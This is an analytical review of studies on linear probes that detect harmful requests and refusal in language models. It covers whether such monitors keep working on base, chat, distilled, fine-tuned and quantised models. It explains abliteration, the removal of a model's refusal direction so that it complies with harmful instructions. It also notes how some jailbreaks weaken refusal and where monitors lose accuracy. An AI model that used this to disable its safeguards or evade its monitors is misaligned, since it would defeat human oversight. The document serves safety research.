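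Summed over layers, the harm-specific push from the feed-forward outputs grew in all 18 pairs after alignment training, while the push from attention grew in only 12. The feed-forward push also moved towards the end of the network. The last quarter of the layers supplied a median of 23% of the positive feed-forward push in base models and 64% in aligned ones. Weng and colleagues checked whether the feed-forward outputs were pushing harder towards every kind of word by comparing refusal words with 16 control vocabularies. The push towards refusal words was 1.1 times as strong as the push towards the controls before alignment training and 4.2 times as strong afterwards.

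They measured base models at the end of the plain prompt and aligned models at the end of the chat template, so the template could account for part of the difference. When they repeated the measurement in six pairs, using the same input and position for both models, the feed-forward push still increased in all six.

In OLMo-3, which has public checkpoints from every training stage, the refusal direction is largely absent from the base model. Reblitz-Richardson subtracted the average hidden state for requests that the final model accepts from the average for requests it refuses, then repeated the calculation with the base model's hidden states for the same two groups of requests. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.155, an angle of about 81 degrees. Unrelated directions would typically have a similarity of 0.012, or up to about 0.07 allowing for the uneven spread of hidden states,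 so the base model has a weak forerunner of the refusal direction. Estimation noise doesn't explain the low similarity, because directions computed from separate halves of the prompts agreed almost perfectly.

Under Tsatsos's formula for round clouds of points, the AUROC of a probe that is 81 degrees off would fall from 0.96 to about 0.61. A detector that points along the refusal direction could therefore fail on the base model even though a new probe would work there.

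### Moving a detector from an aligned model to its base

In *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, Subhadip Mitra trained a detector on each of two instruction-tuned models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and then applied it unchanged to the matching base model. The detector averages the hidden states of the first five tokens of a response to detect whether the model has begun to comply with a harmful request. AUROC fell from 0.942 on the instruction-tuned model to 0.717 on the base model for Mistral, and from 1.000 to 0.700 for Llama.

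Mitra took these figures to mean that the signal is partly present after pretraining and that alignment training amplifies it. However, the paper is weak evidence, because he writes in a note on its second version that errors in the evaluation code leave its empirical results unsupported. Those results include the cosine similarities between the probes of different model families.

Even if his figures are correct, they would not support his interpretation, because he reports no new probe fitted to the base models to rule out mismatched coordinates. There is better evidence for transfer from base models to chat models. Tsatsos found that probes trained on four base models kept a similar AUROC on their chat successors.

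### Models with refusal removed

A base model lacks instruction-following as well as refusal. To study refusal alone, researchers can remove it from an aligned model. Arditi and colleagues introduced a way to do this in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). They computed the difference between the average hidden states for harmful and harmless instructions, and scaled it to length 1 to get a direction *r*. At every layer and token, they then removed the part of the hidden state that lies along *r*:

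*h*′ = *h* − (*r*·*h*)*r*

The edited chat models complied with harmful instructions they had refused before. Adding the direction instead of removing it made the models refuse harmless instructions. People call models with the direction permanently removed "abliterated".

The formula also gives the immediate effect on a probe. The new score is

*w*·*h*′ + *b* = *w*·*h* + *b* − (*r*·*h*)(*w*·*r*)

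If *w* points along *r*, the first and last terms cancel and every prompt gets the same score, *b*. If *w* is at right angles to *r*, the score doesn't change. In practice, the edit also changes what later layers compute, so the full effect has to be measured experimentally.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports tests of linear probes on an abliterated Llama 3 8B Instruct. Abliteration raised the original model's average harmfulness score from 0.09 to 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1. Probes fitted from scratch to an abliterated version still separated harmful from benign responses with an AUROC of 0.89. For Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, which had no safety mechanism to remove, the AUROC was 0.88. The researchers trained the probes on 1,500 labelled responses and tested them on another 500.

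These probes read the tokens of a response, which may contain openly harmful text, so they provide less evidence about recognising a harmful request. The researchers also report the result from the layer that scored best on the test data, which slightly inflates it, and give no figure for Llama before abliteration. The results therefore show that a detector can work on a model without refusal, but not whether removing refusal reduced the detector's accuracy.

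Reblitz-Richardson compared OLMo-3 before and after removing its refusal direction. The model's refusal rate fell from 25% to zero, while a probe for moral content stayed at 100% accuracy. But separating moral from neutral text is easier than judging requests, and a probe can keep a perfect score even when some of the signal is lost.

### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

These results contradict the first reading of the claim, because simple classifiers work on base models and on models with refusal removed. Alignment training mainly adds the step from recognising harm to refusing. It can still matter to a particular detector, depending on whether that detector reads the model's recognition of harm or its refusal.

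A detector's training data rarely shows whether it has learned to detect harmfulness or refusal, because a well-aligned model refuses nearly all the harmful requests. Token position is a better clue, because harmfulness is clearest at the end of the user's instruction and refusal is clearest at the end of the chat template. The two signals also appear at different points in models that reason before they answer. In six Qwen models, Weng and colleagues could detect harmfulness throughout the reasoning, but the strong push towards refusal appeared only at the start of the answer.

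By this standard, Duan's detector uses only the last token, where the refusal signal is strongest. Tsatsos's original probes read base models, which have had no refusal training, so the probes must rely on harmfulness or on wording that goes with it. The Hidden State Filter is a mixed case, because the tokens it uses on Llama-2 cover both positions, and on Mistral it blocked requests that the model would have answered.

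A more direct test uses harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. A detector of harm should flag the first group and pass the second, while a detector of refusal should do the opposite. Results on the second group are harder to interpret, because Weng and colleagues found that harmless prompts that a model refuses also get raised harmfulness scores. The model seems to misclassify many of these prompts as harmful, so even a pure harm detector would flag some of them.

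Changing the model's internal states can also separate a harm signal from a refusal signal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that pushing a model along its refusal direction may make it refuse without changing whether it classifies the request as harmful. A harm detector should then give roughly the same score even though the model's behaviour changes.

Refusal rates cannot replace such tests. A model that starts answering harmful requests may no longer recognise them as harmful, or may recognise them but fail to refuse. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that the first problem calls for more or better safety data, and the second for repairing the link between recognition and refusal. A harm detector would still work only in the second case, where it could block requests the model no longer refuses. Some jailbreaks appear to cause the second problem.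 Weng and colleagues found that some weaken the push towards refusal but leave the signs of harmfulness fairly strong, although others weaken both.

### An experiment that would isolate alignment training

The second reading, that a detector fails on a model with different alignment training, is harder to dismiss. Testing it requires aligning one base model in several ways. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) come closest to this in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*. They trained three versions each of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. One version used ordinary supervised fine-tuning, another used supervised examples that reason about safety before answering, and the third used ORPO, a form of preference training.

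The recipes produced very different behaviour. On StrongREJECT, attacks succeeded 65.5% of the time against the Llama base model, 34.3% after ordinary fine-tuning, 6.7% after fine-tuning with reasoning and 1.2% after ORPO. Nguyen and colleagues also computed the direction between the average hidden states for harmful and harmless prompts. In all three families, each recipe gave a direction different from the base model's and from those of the other recipes. The version trained with reasoning differed most from the others.

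In Gemma's later layers, the cosine similarity between the directions after ordinary fine-tuning and after ORPO fell from 0.8 to 0.72. By the formula for round clouds, a detector with an AUROC of 0.96 on one version would score about 0.90 on the other at the lower similarity, so it would be noticeably worse but still useful. This is only an estimate, since Nguyen and colleagues did not test a probe from one version on another. They describe the training data as fixed, but the supervised versions used 20,000 prompts and ORPO used a different set of 11,179, so the versions differed in data as well as training method.

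Holding the base model fixed is essential because models that were pretrained differently can refuse differently even after the same alignment recipe. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) applied one recipe to six versions of a model that differed in the last part of pretraining. Their refusal rates were close after supervised fine-tuning but diverged clearly after preference training.

A complete experiment would need at least five versions of one base model: the unchanged base, one trained only on harmless instructions, one trained on the same instructions plus refusals, one given preference training on the same requests, and a repeat of the refusal-trained version with a different random seed. The harmless-only version separates the effect of learning to follow instructions from that of learning to refuse. The repeated run shows how much chance differences in training degrade a detector's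 performance.

Every version of the model would receive the same text in the same template, and the probe would use the same layer, token position and training prompts. The test prompts would come from datasets not used to train the probe and would include harmless prompts worded like the harmful ones. Researchers would fit a new probe to each version and also apply each existing detector, unchanged, to all the other versions.

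If new probes did clearly worse on the base and harmless-only versions, the signal would depend on safety training. If new probes did well on every version, but detectors failed between recipes and still worked between the two repeated runs, the recipe would determine whether a detector transfers. If detectors also worked across recipes, transfer would not require similar alignment training for that base model.

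Researchers could run much of this without training another language model, because Nguyen and colleagues have released theirs. Each of the three families has a base model and three aligned versions, so there are 12 models to fit probes to. Applying each probe to the other three models in its family would give 36 transfers. The release has no version trained only on harmless instructions, and ORPO's training data would still differ, but the two supervised versions of each base model would allow a fairly clean comparison.

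## From a base model to its chat and distilled successors

A developer who trains a probe on a base model may want to keep using it on models later trained from that base. Tsatsos tested such reuse with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. He trained a probe on each base model and applied it, with its weights and standardisation unchanged, to two successors. One was the chat model released by the base model's developer. The other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by distillation, which means training a model on text written by a stronger one. DeepSeek fine-tuned each base model on 800,000 samples curated with its R1 reasoning model, without reinforcement learning.

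Distillation changes the hidden states considerably. In a preliminary run, the hidden states of a base model and its distilled successor had cosine similarities of 0.79 to 0.96 on the same prompt. For models that other researchers had trained from the same bases by reinforcement learning alone, the similarity was at least 0.9998, and the base probe's AUROC changed by no more than 0.002. Tsatsos left these models out of the main study because they had barely changed, so they couldn't be used to test whether a probe still works after its model changes.

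### Alarming words in safe and unsafe prompts

A probe can't easily do well on XSTest just by spotting keywords, because the safe and unsafe prompts contain the same alarming words. The safe prompts come in ten types, including figurative language, historical events and words with two meanings.

Tsatsos grouped each safe type with its unsafe counterpart, which gave eight groups. Six have 25 safe and 25 unsafe prompts. The other two, on discrimination and privacy, each combine two safe types, so they have 50 safe prompts and 25 unsafe ones. Tsatsos trained the probe on seven groups and tested it on the eighth, repeating this until every group had been tested once. Splitting the prompts at random would have put prompts with the same alarming words in both the training and test data, which could have helped the probe on the test.

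The test group also played no part in choosing the layer. Tsatsos fitted a simple classifier at every layer to six of the seven training groups, scored it on the seventh, and kept the layer with the best average score. The choice was not very stable, ranging from layer 12 to layer 23 for Llama-3.1-8B depending on the test group. Using one fixed layer for each base model gave similar results, with AUROC changes on the successors between −0.019 and +0.027.

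All the models received the prompts as raw text, without a chat template. The base model and its successors therefore processed the same tokens, so any difference in their hidden states came from their weights. But people normally use a chat model with its template, and the experiment doesn't show how a probe trained on the base model would perform on a chat model in that format.

### Accuracy before and after the move

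The table gives the average AUROC over the eight XSTest tests. A model's safety direction runs from its average hidden state on the safe prompts to its average hidden state on the unsafe ones, and rotation is the angle between the base model's safety direction and the successor's. The last column is for a new probe that Tsatsos trained on the successor with the same prompts and layer.

| Base model | Successor | Rotation | Base probe on base | Base probe on successor | New probe on successor |
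|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Distilled | 34.9° | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Chat | 33.6° | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled | 35.1° | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Chat | 24.2° | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Distilled | 31.2° | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Chat | 17.4° | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distilled | 30.5° | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 |
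| Qwen2.5-32B | Chat | 17.1° | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 |

Moving the probe changed its AUROC by between −0.011 and +0.027, but the true changes could be larger. For the distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the 95% interval includes losses of up to 0.045, and that interval is too narrow because any two of the eight tests share most of their training prompts. The agreement across four model families is better evidence than any single result.

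Tsatsos also trained probes on all of XSTest and tested them on OR-Bench, a benchmark for unnecessary refusals, using 1,319 benign prompts that sound harmful and 655 toxic ones. AUROC was much lower for every model, but the move to a successor again changed it little, by between −0.015 and +0.053.

| Base model | Base probe on base | Base probe on distilled | New probe on distilled | Base probe on chat | New probe on chat |
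|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.747 | 0.737 | 0.746 | 0.763 | 0.735 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.669 | 0.711 | 0.713 | 0.693 | 0.752 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.702 | 0.713 | 0.724 | 0.755 | 0.815 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.840 | 0.825 | 0.847 | 0.851 | 0.871 |

A developer deciding whether to retrain should compare the old and new probes on the successor, because the old probe's AUROC on the base model is no longer relevant. On XSTest, retraining would have raised AUROC by 0.006 to 0.033. On OR-Bench, it would have raised AUROC by about 0.06 for two of the chat models, even though the old probe did better on both than on their base models. For the Qwen2.5-Math-7B chat model, the old probe beat the new one by 0.028. A new probe trained on only 450 prompts may not do better on an unfamiliar dataset.

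### Why a 30-degree rotation does little damage

The size of the rotation didn't predict the change in AUROC. On XSTest, the four distilled models rotated by 30 to 35 degrees, and their AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.010. The two chat models that rotated least, by about 17 degrees, had AUROC changes of +0.027 and +0.006.

The rotation was not specific to safety either, and distillation seems to turn most directions by a similar amount. Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to harm. Thirty-five came from splitting the eight prompt groups into two sets of four in every possible way, and the other three from features such as whether the prompt starts with "How". Under distillation, the safety direction rotated about as much as those 35, slightly more in three families and slightly less in the fourth.

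If rotation were the only thing that mattered, the loss would be easy to calculate. Let *d*′ be the distance between the average scores of the two classes, divided by the spread of scores within a class. For scores that follow a bell curve with the same spread in both classes,

AUROC = Φ(*d*′/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the case of round clouds, a probe that is 30 degrees off keeps a share of cos 30°, or 0.87, of *d*′.

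Losing 13% of the separation would lower an AUROC of 0.93 only to about 0.90. The successors were also easier to classify than their base models. In all eight cases, the new probe's XSTest score was higher than the base probe's score on the base model, by up to 0.052. This gain offset most or all of the loss from rotation, so the old probe's AUROC hardly changed.

To isolate the effect of rotation, Tsatsos divided the old probe's *d*′ on the successor by the new probe's. For the distilled Qwen2.5-14B, the AUROCs of 0.903 and 0.923 correspond to *d*′ values of 1.84 and 2.02, a ratio of 0.91. Calculating the ratio for each test and then averaging gives 0.92. For the angle of 31.2 degrees, the formula predicts 0.86. Across the four distilled models, it predicts ratios of 0.82 to 0.86, and Tsatsos measured 0.88 to 0.98.

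Real hidden states don't form round clouds, and this could explain the difference. Suppose the prompts within each class have a spread of σ along the safety direction and *r*σ along a second direction at right angles to it. Fine-tuning then rotates both clouds by θ towards that second direction, while the probe keeps measuring along the original one. The distance between the class averages shrinks by a factor of cos θ, as before. But the spread that the probe measures also changes, to σ√(cos²θ + *r*² sin²θ). The share of the separation that remains is

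cos θ / √(cos²θ + *r*² sin²θ)

For a rotation of 30 degrees, this gives:

| Spread in the second direction, relative to the first (*r*) | Share of separation kept |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.65 |

If the prompts barely vary along the second direction, the distance between the classes and the spread within them shrink together, so the classes overlap no more than before. If the prompts vary a lot in that direction, the rotation adds noise to the score and does more damage than the simple formula predicts. The angle of rotation alone is therefore a poor guide to whether the probe still works.

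Tsatsos didn't measure the spread in the directions the models rotated towards, and describes the higher-than-predicted shares as exploratory. Those shares come from only four models. The chat models show no such pattern, with two keeping more separation than the formula predicts and two keeping less.

### Wording that every model encodes

A probe could also transfer well because it relies on the wording of the prompt. A language model needs to represent the words it has just processed, whatever its later training, so a base model and its successors should all encode them. A probe that learned phrasing and trigger words might therefore work on all of these models, even if it never learned how they represent harm.

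The classifiers that Wang and colleagues tested on unfamiliar harmful prompts did about equally badly with base and chat models.

| Model | Version | Accuracy on familiar data | Accuracy on AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | Base | 99.2% | 33.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Chat | 99.6% | 34.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Base | 99.6% | 46.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Chat | 99.5% | 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Base | 99.6% | 45.7% |
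| Qwen2.5-14B | Chat | 99.6% | 43.4% |

Wang and colleagues write that the chat models did marginally better on unfamiliar data, but in their figures this is true only of Gemma. Alignment training made little difference to what the classifiers learned. Classifiers trained on the first layer, where the model has done very little processing, were still 94% to 98% accurate on familiar data. When asked directly whether prompts were harmful, the chat models classified at least 96.5% of them correctly on four datasets that included AdvBench, so they could identify harmful prompts that the classifiers missed.

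Keywords alone don't explain Tsatsos's XSTest results. The best text-only classifier, which used sequences of three to five characters, had an AUROC of 0.728, compared with 0.878 to 0.931 for the probes on the base models. The probes scored higher in every test for every model. But the comparison somewhat favors the probes, because the text classifier had to learn word meanings from about 400 prompts, while the probes used a language model that had learned them from a huge amount of text. A small, unrelated language model would have been a stronger baseline, because it would also represent "murder" as similar to "kill".

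The probes' lead was smaller on OR-Bench, where the text classifier reached 0.640 and the four base-model probes scored 0.03 to 0.20 higher. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts, but also 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sound harmful. They hardly ever flagged ordinary requests, such as one for tips on staying healthy. Training on XSTest seems to have taught the probes to handle the kind of misleading prompt it contains, but not the kind in OR-Bench.

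The words associated with the safety direction are a further hint. Tsatsos applied the output matrix of Qwen2.5-14B to this direction, and the highest-scoring words on the unsafe side included "anonymous", "sex" and "contraception", which are topics of XSTest's prompts. None of the top words related to refusal. The method is indirect and produced only meaningless word fragments for two of the four families, so Tsatsos draws no conclusions from it.

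The probes therefore seem to use a mixture of meaning and surface cues. The XSTest and OR-Bench results can't show which of the two transfers to a successor, but better data could. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) had Claude rewrite harmful requests and produce a harmless version of each that kept as many of the words as possible. In one pair, a question about which home printer makes passable twenty-pound notes becomes a question about stage money. When a word kept appearing only in the harmful requests or only in the harmless ones, they had later pairs use it in the other kind. They fitted a separate probe to each of 20 base models. Applying those probes to the models' chat versions would show whether they still transfer when the wording gives much less help.

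### Privacy probes that lose accuracy

Das and Fioretto (2026) had less success moving probes from base models to chat models in *NeuroFilter*. Their probes monitor an AI agent with access to personal records and detect attempts to obtain information that the person asking shouldn't have. In one scenario, an insurance agent is allowed to ask about a patient's latest hospital visit but not about the rest of the patient's medical history.

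In one study, probes moved from Qwen2.5-7B to its chat version lost accuracy at most layers, although several later layers kept high accuracy. The results were similar for moves from Qwen2.5-7B to a coding model and from Qwen2.5-14B to its chat version. Tsatsos also tested the 14B pair and found that the harm probe's AUROC rose by 0.027. A simpler classifier in Tsatsos's study never lost more than 0.03 at any layer of any successor model. Since the two studies disagree about the same pair of models, the difference must come from the probes, the prompts or the measurements.

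The choice of metric may explain part of it. Das and Fioretto report accuracy, which a uniform shift in the scores can lower without affecting AUROC. But they also found that the gap between the scores of malicious and benign prompts became noisier after the move, which suggests the direction changed as well.

The privacy probes detect something quite different from harm. A general harmfulness probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B never exceeded 65% accuracy on the privacy prompts. Even the directions for two privacy scenarios, one about insurance and one about scheduling meetings, were nearly perpendicular in the same model. A result for one of these properties may not apply to another.

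The training data may also make the privacy probes more fragile. The insurance dataset's 16,000 examples combine only 80 prompts with 200 personal profiles. Das and Fioretto put each combination of prompt and profile in only the training data or only the test data, but the same prompt could appear in both with different profiles. A probe could therefore score close to 100% on the original model by learning to recognise the 80 prompts, and training would not push it towards a more general direction that might survive fine-tuning.

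Das and Fioretto recommend retraining the probes after fine-tuning because it takes few resources. Reusing the old probes at layers where they stayed accurate would save little work, because a developer has to run labelled prompts through the new model to find those layers, and the resulting hidden states are all that's needed to fit new probes.

### Facts, truthfulness and refusal

Tsatsos cites *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (Shrivastava and Holtzman, 2025) as evidence that probes trained on base models "often" transfer to chat models, but the paper says "sometimes". Its probes predict numbers that a chat model normally refuses to give, such as the model's estimate of a country's average IQ, and don't detect harmful requests. Shrivastava and Holtzman gave Gemma-2 and Yi models a neutral sentence stating that a document describes a certain country, occupation,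 politician or invented name. They trained a linear probe to predict the base model's answer from the hidden state for this sentence, then applied the probe to the chat model's hidden states and compared its predictions with the jailbroken chat model's answers.

For countries, the base-trained probes predicted these answers about as well as probes trained on the chat model. Transfer was much less reliable for politicians and invented names, though in many of these cases the chat model's own probes also did badly. Trigger words can't explain the successes, because the neutral sentence doesn't mention IQ or any other sensitive subject. However, the probes were apparently tested on the same countries they were trained on, so a probe could have memorised a number for each country and only had to recognise the country in the chat model. Shrivastava and Holtzman also measured correlation, which,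 like AUROC, doesn't change if every prediction shifts by the same amount.

Whether a probe still works after further training may depend on when the model learned the property the probe detects. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li et al., 2025) compared base models with their fine-tuned and chat versions, mainly for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The direction separating true statements from false ones was very similar before and after the additional training, and adding the base model's direction to the later models' hidden states changed their answers as intended. The refusal direction differed between the base and later models, and the base model's version had only a limited effect on the later ones.

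These results measure steering rather than detection, so they don't translate directly into AUROC. They do suggest that a probe for harmful requests trained on the base model can carry over to the chat model because base models already separate harmful prompts from benign ones. The base model would provide little training signal for a probe meant to detect whether the chat model is about to refuse, so a developer would do better to train that probe on the chat model from the start.

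## Fine-tuning and quantisation under a frozen detector

Developers may also compress a chat model that is already in use so that it runs on cheaper hardware, or fine-tune it briefly for a new task. Duan measured how these changes affect linear probes fitted to two chat models from 2024, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, without changing the probes' weights. Compression hardly affected the probes, but after fine-tuning, AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in nearly half of the tests.

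### Rounding weights and adding to them

Quantisation stores a model's weights in fewer bits. Seven billion weights take up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each and about 3.5 gigabytes at four bits. An eight-bit number has 256 possible values and a four-bit number only 16, so the software rounds each weight to the nearest available value. If the largest weight in a block is 0.8 and the available values are evenly spaced, a weight of 0.137 becomes 0.139 in eight bits and 0.114 in four.

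Duan used five formats. INT8 uses eight bits per weight, and NF4 uses four, with its values spaced more closely near zero, where most weights lie. GPTQ and AWQ use sample text to find a rounding that changes the model's computations less. W8A8 rounds both weights and activations to eight bits.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a model while leaving its original weights alone. For a weight matrix W, it trains two thin matrices, U and V, and the model then uses

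W′ = W + UV

If W has 3,584 rows and columns, it contains 12.8 million numbers. At rank 16, which Duan chose, U has 16 columns and V has 16 rows, so together they contain about 115,000 numbers, less than 1% of W. A developer can keep the addition separate or merge it into W. QLoRA quantises the original weights first, then trains the addition on top of the quantised model.

For each model, Duan trained one LoRA adapter to follow general instructions, one to refuse unsafe requests and one to remove personal data from text. Duan tested each adapter both as a separate module and merged into the model's weights, which gave six updates. A QLoRA adapter for safety and the five quantised formats brought the total to twelve.

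### Big drops after fine-tuning

The probes cover four tasks, which Duan calls monitors. One detects harmful prompts from WildGuardMix, a public AI safety dataset, and another detects text that contains personal data. A third separates high-stakes from low-stakes situations in synthetic prompts built from matched templates. The fourth, called "refusal-compliance", separates safe from unsafe prompts in XSTest.

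Each dataset has at most 1,000 prompts, 70% of which are used for training. The probes read the last token of the chat-formatted prompt at layers 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24. At each layer, Duan fitted five probes to different random selections of 85% of the training prompts.

A cell is one combination of model, monitor, update, layer and probe. The full design has 2 × 4 × 12 × 6 × 5 = 2,880 cells, but Gemma had no public GPTQ, AWQ or W8A8 version, which leaves 2,520. A big drop is a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05, and a probe fails if its AUROC is below 0.70 after the update. Every probe started with an AUROC of at least 0.75.

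| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Big drops | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INT8, NF4 | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPTQ, AWQ | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| W8A8 | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

The contrast doesn't depend on the 0.05 cutoff. With any cutoff from 0.03 to 0.07, big drops occur in under 7% of the quantised cells and over 35% of the cells in each fine-tuning row.

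However, there is less independent evidence than the number of cells suggests. The five probes at each layer share most of their training prompts, and merging an adapter changes only the rounding, so the merged results nearly duplicate the LoRA results. The 1,680 fine-tuning cells come from eight trained adapters, four per model. When Duan trained the safety adapter with three random seeds, the median change in AUROC varied by up to 0.024. This variation is large compared with the LoRA median of −0.037, although all three runs damaged the probes.

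Duan suggests that quantisation does little harm to a frozen probe because it preserves what the model computes. That can't be the whole explanation, since rotating a model's hidden states can leave its outputs unchanged but would break the probe. The five formats Duan tested also keep the original coordinates and add only small rounding errors. QuaRot, another quantisation method, rotates the hidden states to make them easier to round, and Duan did not test a method of this kind.

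### Differences between the monitors

The results vary widely by monitor. The last column gives the loss that the formula for round clouds predicts if fine-tuning turned every probe's correct direction by 30 degrees.

| Monitor | Median original AUROC | Median change | Big drops | Failures | Predicted loss at 30° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% | 28.4% | 0.035 |
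| Harmfulness | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% | 4.3% | 0.028 |
| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% | 4.0% | 0.016 |
| XSTest safe/unsafe | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% | 0% | 0.010 |

These percentages understate the effect of fine-tuning, because a third of the cells are from quantised models, which had only 16 of the 768 big drops. After fine-tuning alone, big drops therefore occurred in at least 82% of the personal-data cells and half of the harmfulness cells, but in at most 12% of the XSTest cells.

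The monitors that started with the lowest AUROC lost the most. The formula predicts this order even if every direction turns by the same amount, because classes that start far apart can move closer together before many of their scores overlap. Some of the apparent difference in fragility may therefore reflect how well each probe worked initially.

The personal-data monitor lost far more than this would explain. Duan suggests that it relies on small details of the text, which fine-tuning easily displaces, and that training a model to remove personal data changes the states the monitor reads. But in a later experiment, the monitor lost 0.13 to 0.15 under all three adapters tested, and only one of them targeted privacy, so training on personal data can't be the main cause.

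A small change in AUROC can also accompany a larger loss in detection. With the threshold reset for a 1% false-positive rate, the harmfulness probes' true-positive rate fell by a median of ten percentage points. That estimate is rough, because 1% of about 150 benign test prompts is only one or two prompts.

### Why the XSTest monitor held up

Duan concludes from the XSTest results that retraining a behaviour doesn't necessarily break its monitor. But XSTest's labels describe the requests, so the results don't show how well a monitor of actual refusals would work after retraining.

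The monitor's AUROC started high, so some rotation could occur without lowering it much. Safety training may also have strengthened the distinction the monitor uses. The probes read the end of the chat template, where the refusal signal is strongest, and both models probably already refused most of XSTest's unsafe prompts. More training to refuse such prompts could push them further in the same direction. Duan did not test this explanation.

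Duan's test may also have been fairly easy. When Tsatsos held out whole groups of XSTest prompts, probes fitted to chat models reached at most 0.951, well below Duan's median of 0.993. If Duan's probes relied partly on wording shared by the training and test prompts, fine-tuning would have been unlikely to affect them much.

Bakker and Louizos found much larger losses on XSTest at the same six layers. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B chat models on 256 or 512 examples of refusals. The table gives the average change in AUROC for ordinary linear probes.

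| Model | Update | 256 examples | 512 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | LoRA | −0.097 | −0.080 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | QLoRA | −0.093 | −0.098 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | LoRA | −0.081 | −0.051 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | QLoRA | −0.048 | −0.058 |

Quantisation alone lowered the scores of the 7B model's probes by at most 0.003, in line with Duan's results, and those of the 3B model's probes by up to 0.036. The drops after fine-tuning are harder to reconcile between the two studies, because both include Qwen2.5-7B. A few badly affected layers can lower an average without moving a median, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The XSTest monitor's stability therefore seems to depend on the fine-tuning data or other details of the experiment. In the same tests, scores fell less for probes built on distances to anchor prompts.

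These figures also cast doubt on Duan's finding that QLoRA is especially damaging. With the same training data, QLoRA was sometimes more damaging than LoRA and sometimes less. All of Duan's QLoRA adapters were trained for safety, while the LoRA figures also include adapters trained for general instructions and privacy, so the difference between the two methods may come from the purpose of the training.

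Shire and Kim found a much smaller effect. Across nine LoRA runs on a Mistral model, the median change in AUROC was about −0.009, and they could not explain the difference from Duan's −0.037. The way the probes were fitted may matter. Duan fitted 3,584 weights for Qwen with at most about 600 prompts, so many directions could have separated the training data equally well, including some that fine-tuning easily disturbs. Shire and Kim used 3,200 prompts and a strong penalty on large weights. In their separate tests on released models, the worst loss at any layer was 0.106 with the strong penalty and 0.157 with their software's default, which fits this explanation.

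### Has the signal moved or disappeared?

To find out why the frozen probes got worse, Duan fitted new ones to the updated models' hidden states, using labelled prompts, and calculated

recovery = (new probe's AUROC − frozen probe's AUROC) ÷ (original AUROC − frozen probe's AUROC)

If a probe falls from 0.95 to 0.85 and its replacement reaches 0.94, the recovery is 0.09/0.10, or 90%. The median recovery across the 42 cells tested was 98%, so in most of them the updated model still separated the two classes about as well as before, but along a different direction. The median doesn't rule out real losses in some cells.

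In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found the same pattern in much smaller language models. Probes for facts stated in the input fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of further training, and a translation fitted without labels restored them in all nine cases tested. A rotation alone corrected about half of the change, so the hidden states had also stretched or skewed.

Dingeto also produced a case in which the information did disappear. After one form of training pushed the hidden states towards versions reconstructed from a text description, even newly fitted probes lost accuracy. The model still predicted text as well as before, so ordinary checks of language quality would not have revealed the loss.

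### Realigning the old probe

If the signal has only moved, a developer may be able to recover it without labels. Let φ(*x*) be the hidden state for prompt *x* in the original model and φ′(*x*) the one in the updated model. Duan's realignment multiplies the new state by a matrix A and gives the result to the old probe, here called *h*:

realigned score = *h*(Aφ′(*x*))

The usual way to fit A to unlabelled prompts run through both models is least squares, which minimises

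Σ ‖Aφ′(*x*ᵢ) − φ(*x*ᵢ)‖²

Duan fits one matrix, A, for each model, update and layer, so every monitor at that layer can use it. Duan does not specify the fitting method, so Shire and Kim tried two. Ridge regression penalises large entries in A. For Qwen2.5-7B, A has 12.8 million entries, so without the penalty it could fit a few thousand pairs perfectly and still work badly on new prompts. The orthogonal Procrustes method allows only rotations and reflections, so it overfits less easily but can't correct stretching.

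For a linear probe with weights *w*, simple algebra gives

*w*·(Aφ′) = (Aᵀ*w*)·φ′

The realigned detector is therefore an ordinary linear probe on the updated model, with weights Aᵀ*w*, and takes no more compute to run than the old one. In the earlier example with perpendicular axes, the matrix maps a state (*u*, *v*) in B back to (*v*, −*u*). The old weights (1, 0) become (0, 1), the same weights as a probe fitted directly to B.

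Realignment with ridge regression gives the same weights as fitting a new probe to reproduce the old probe's scores. Those scores in effect serve as the labels, so realignment tends to carry over the old probe's mistakes.

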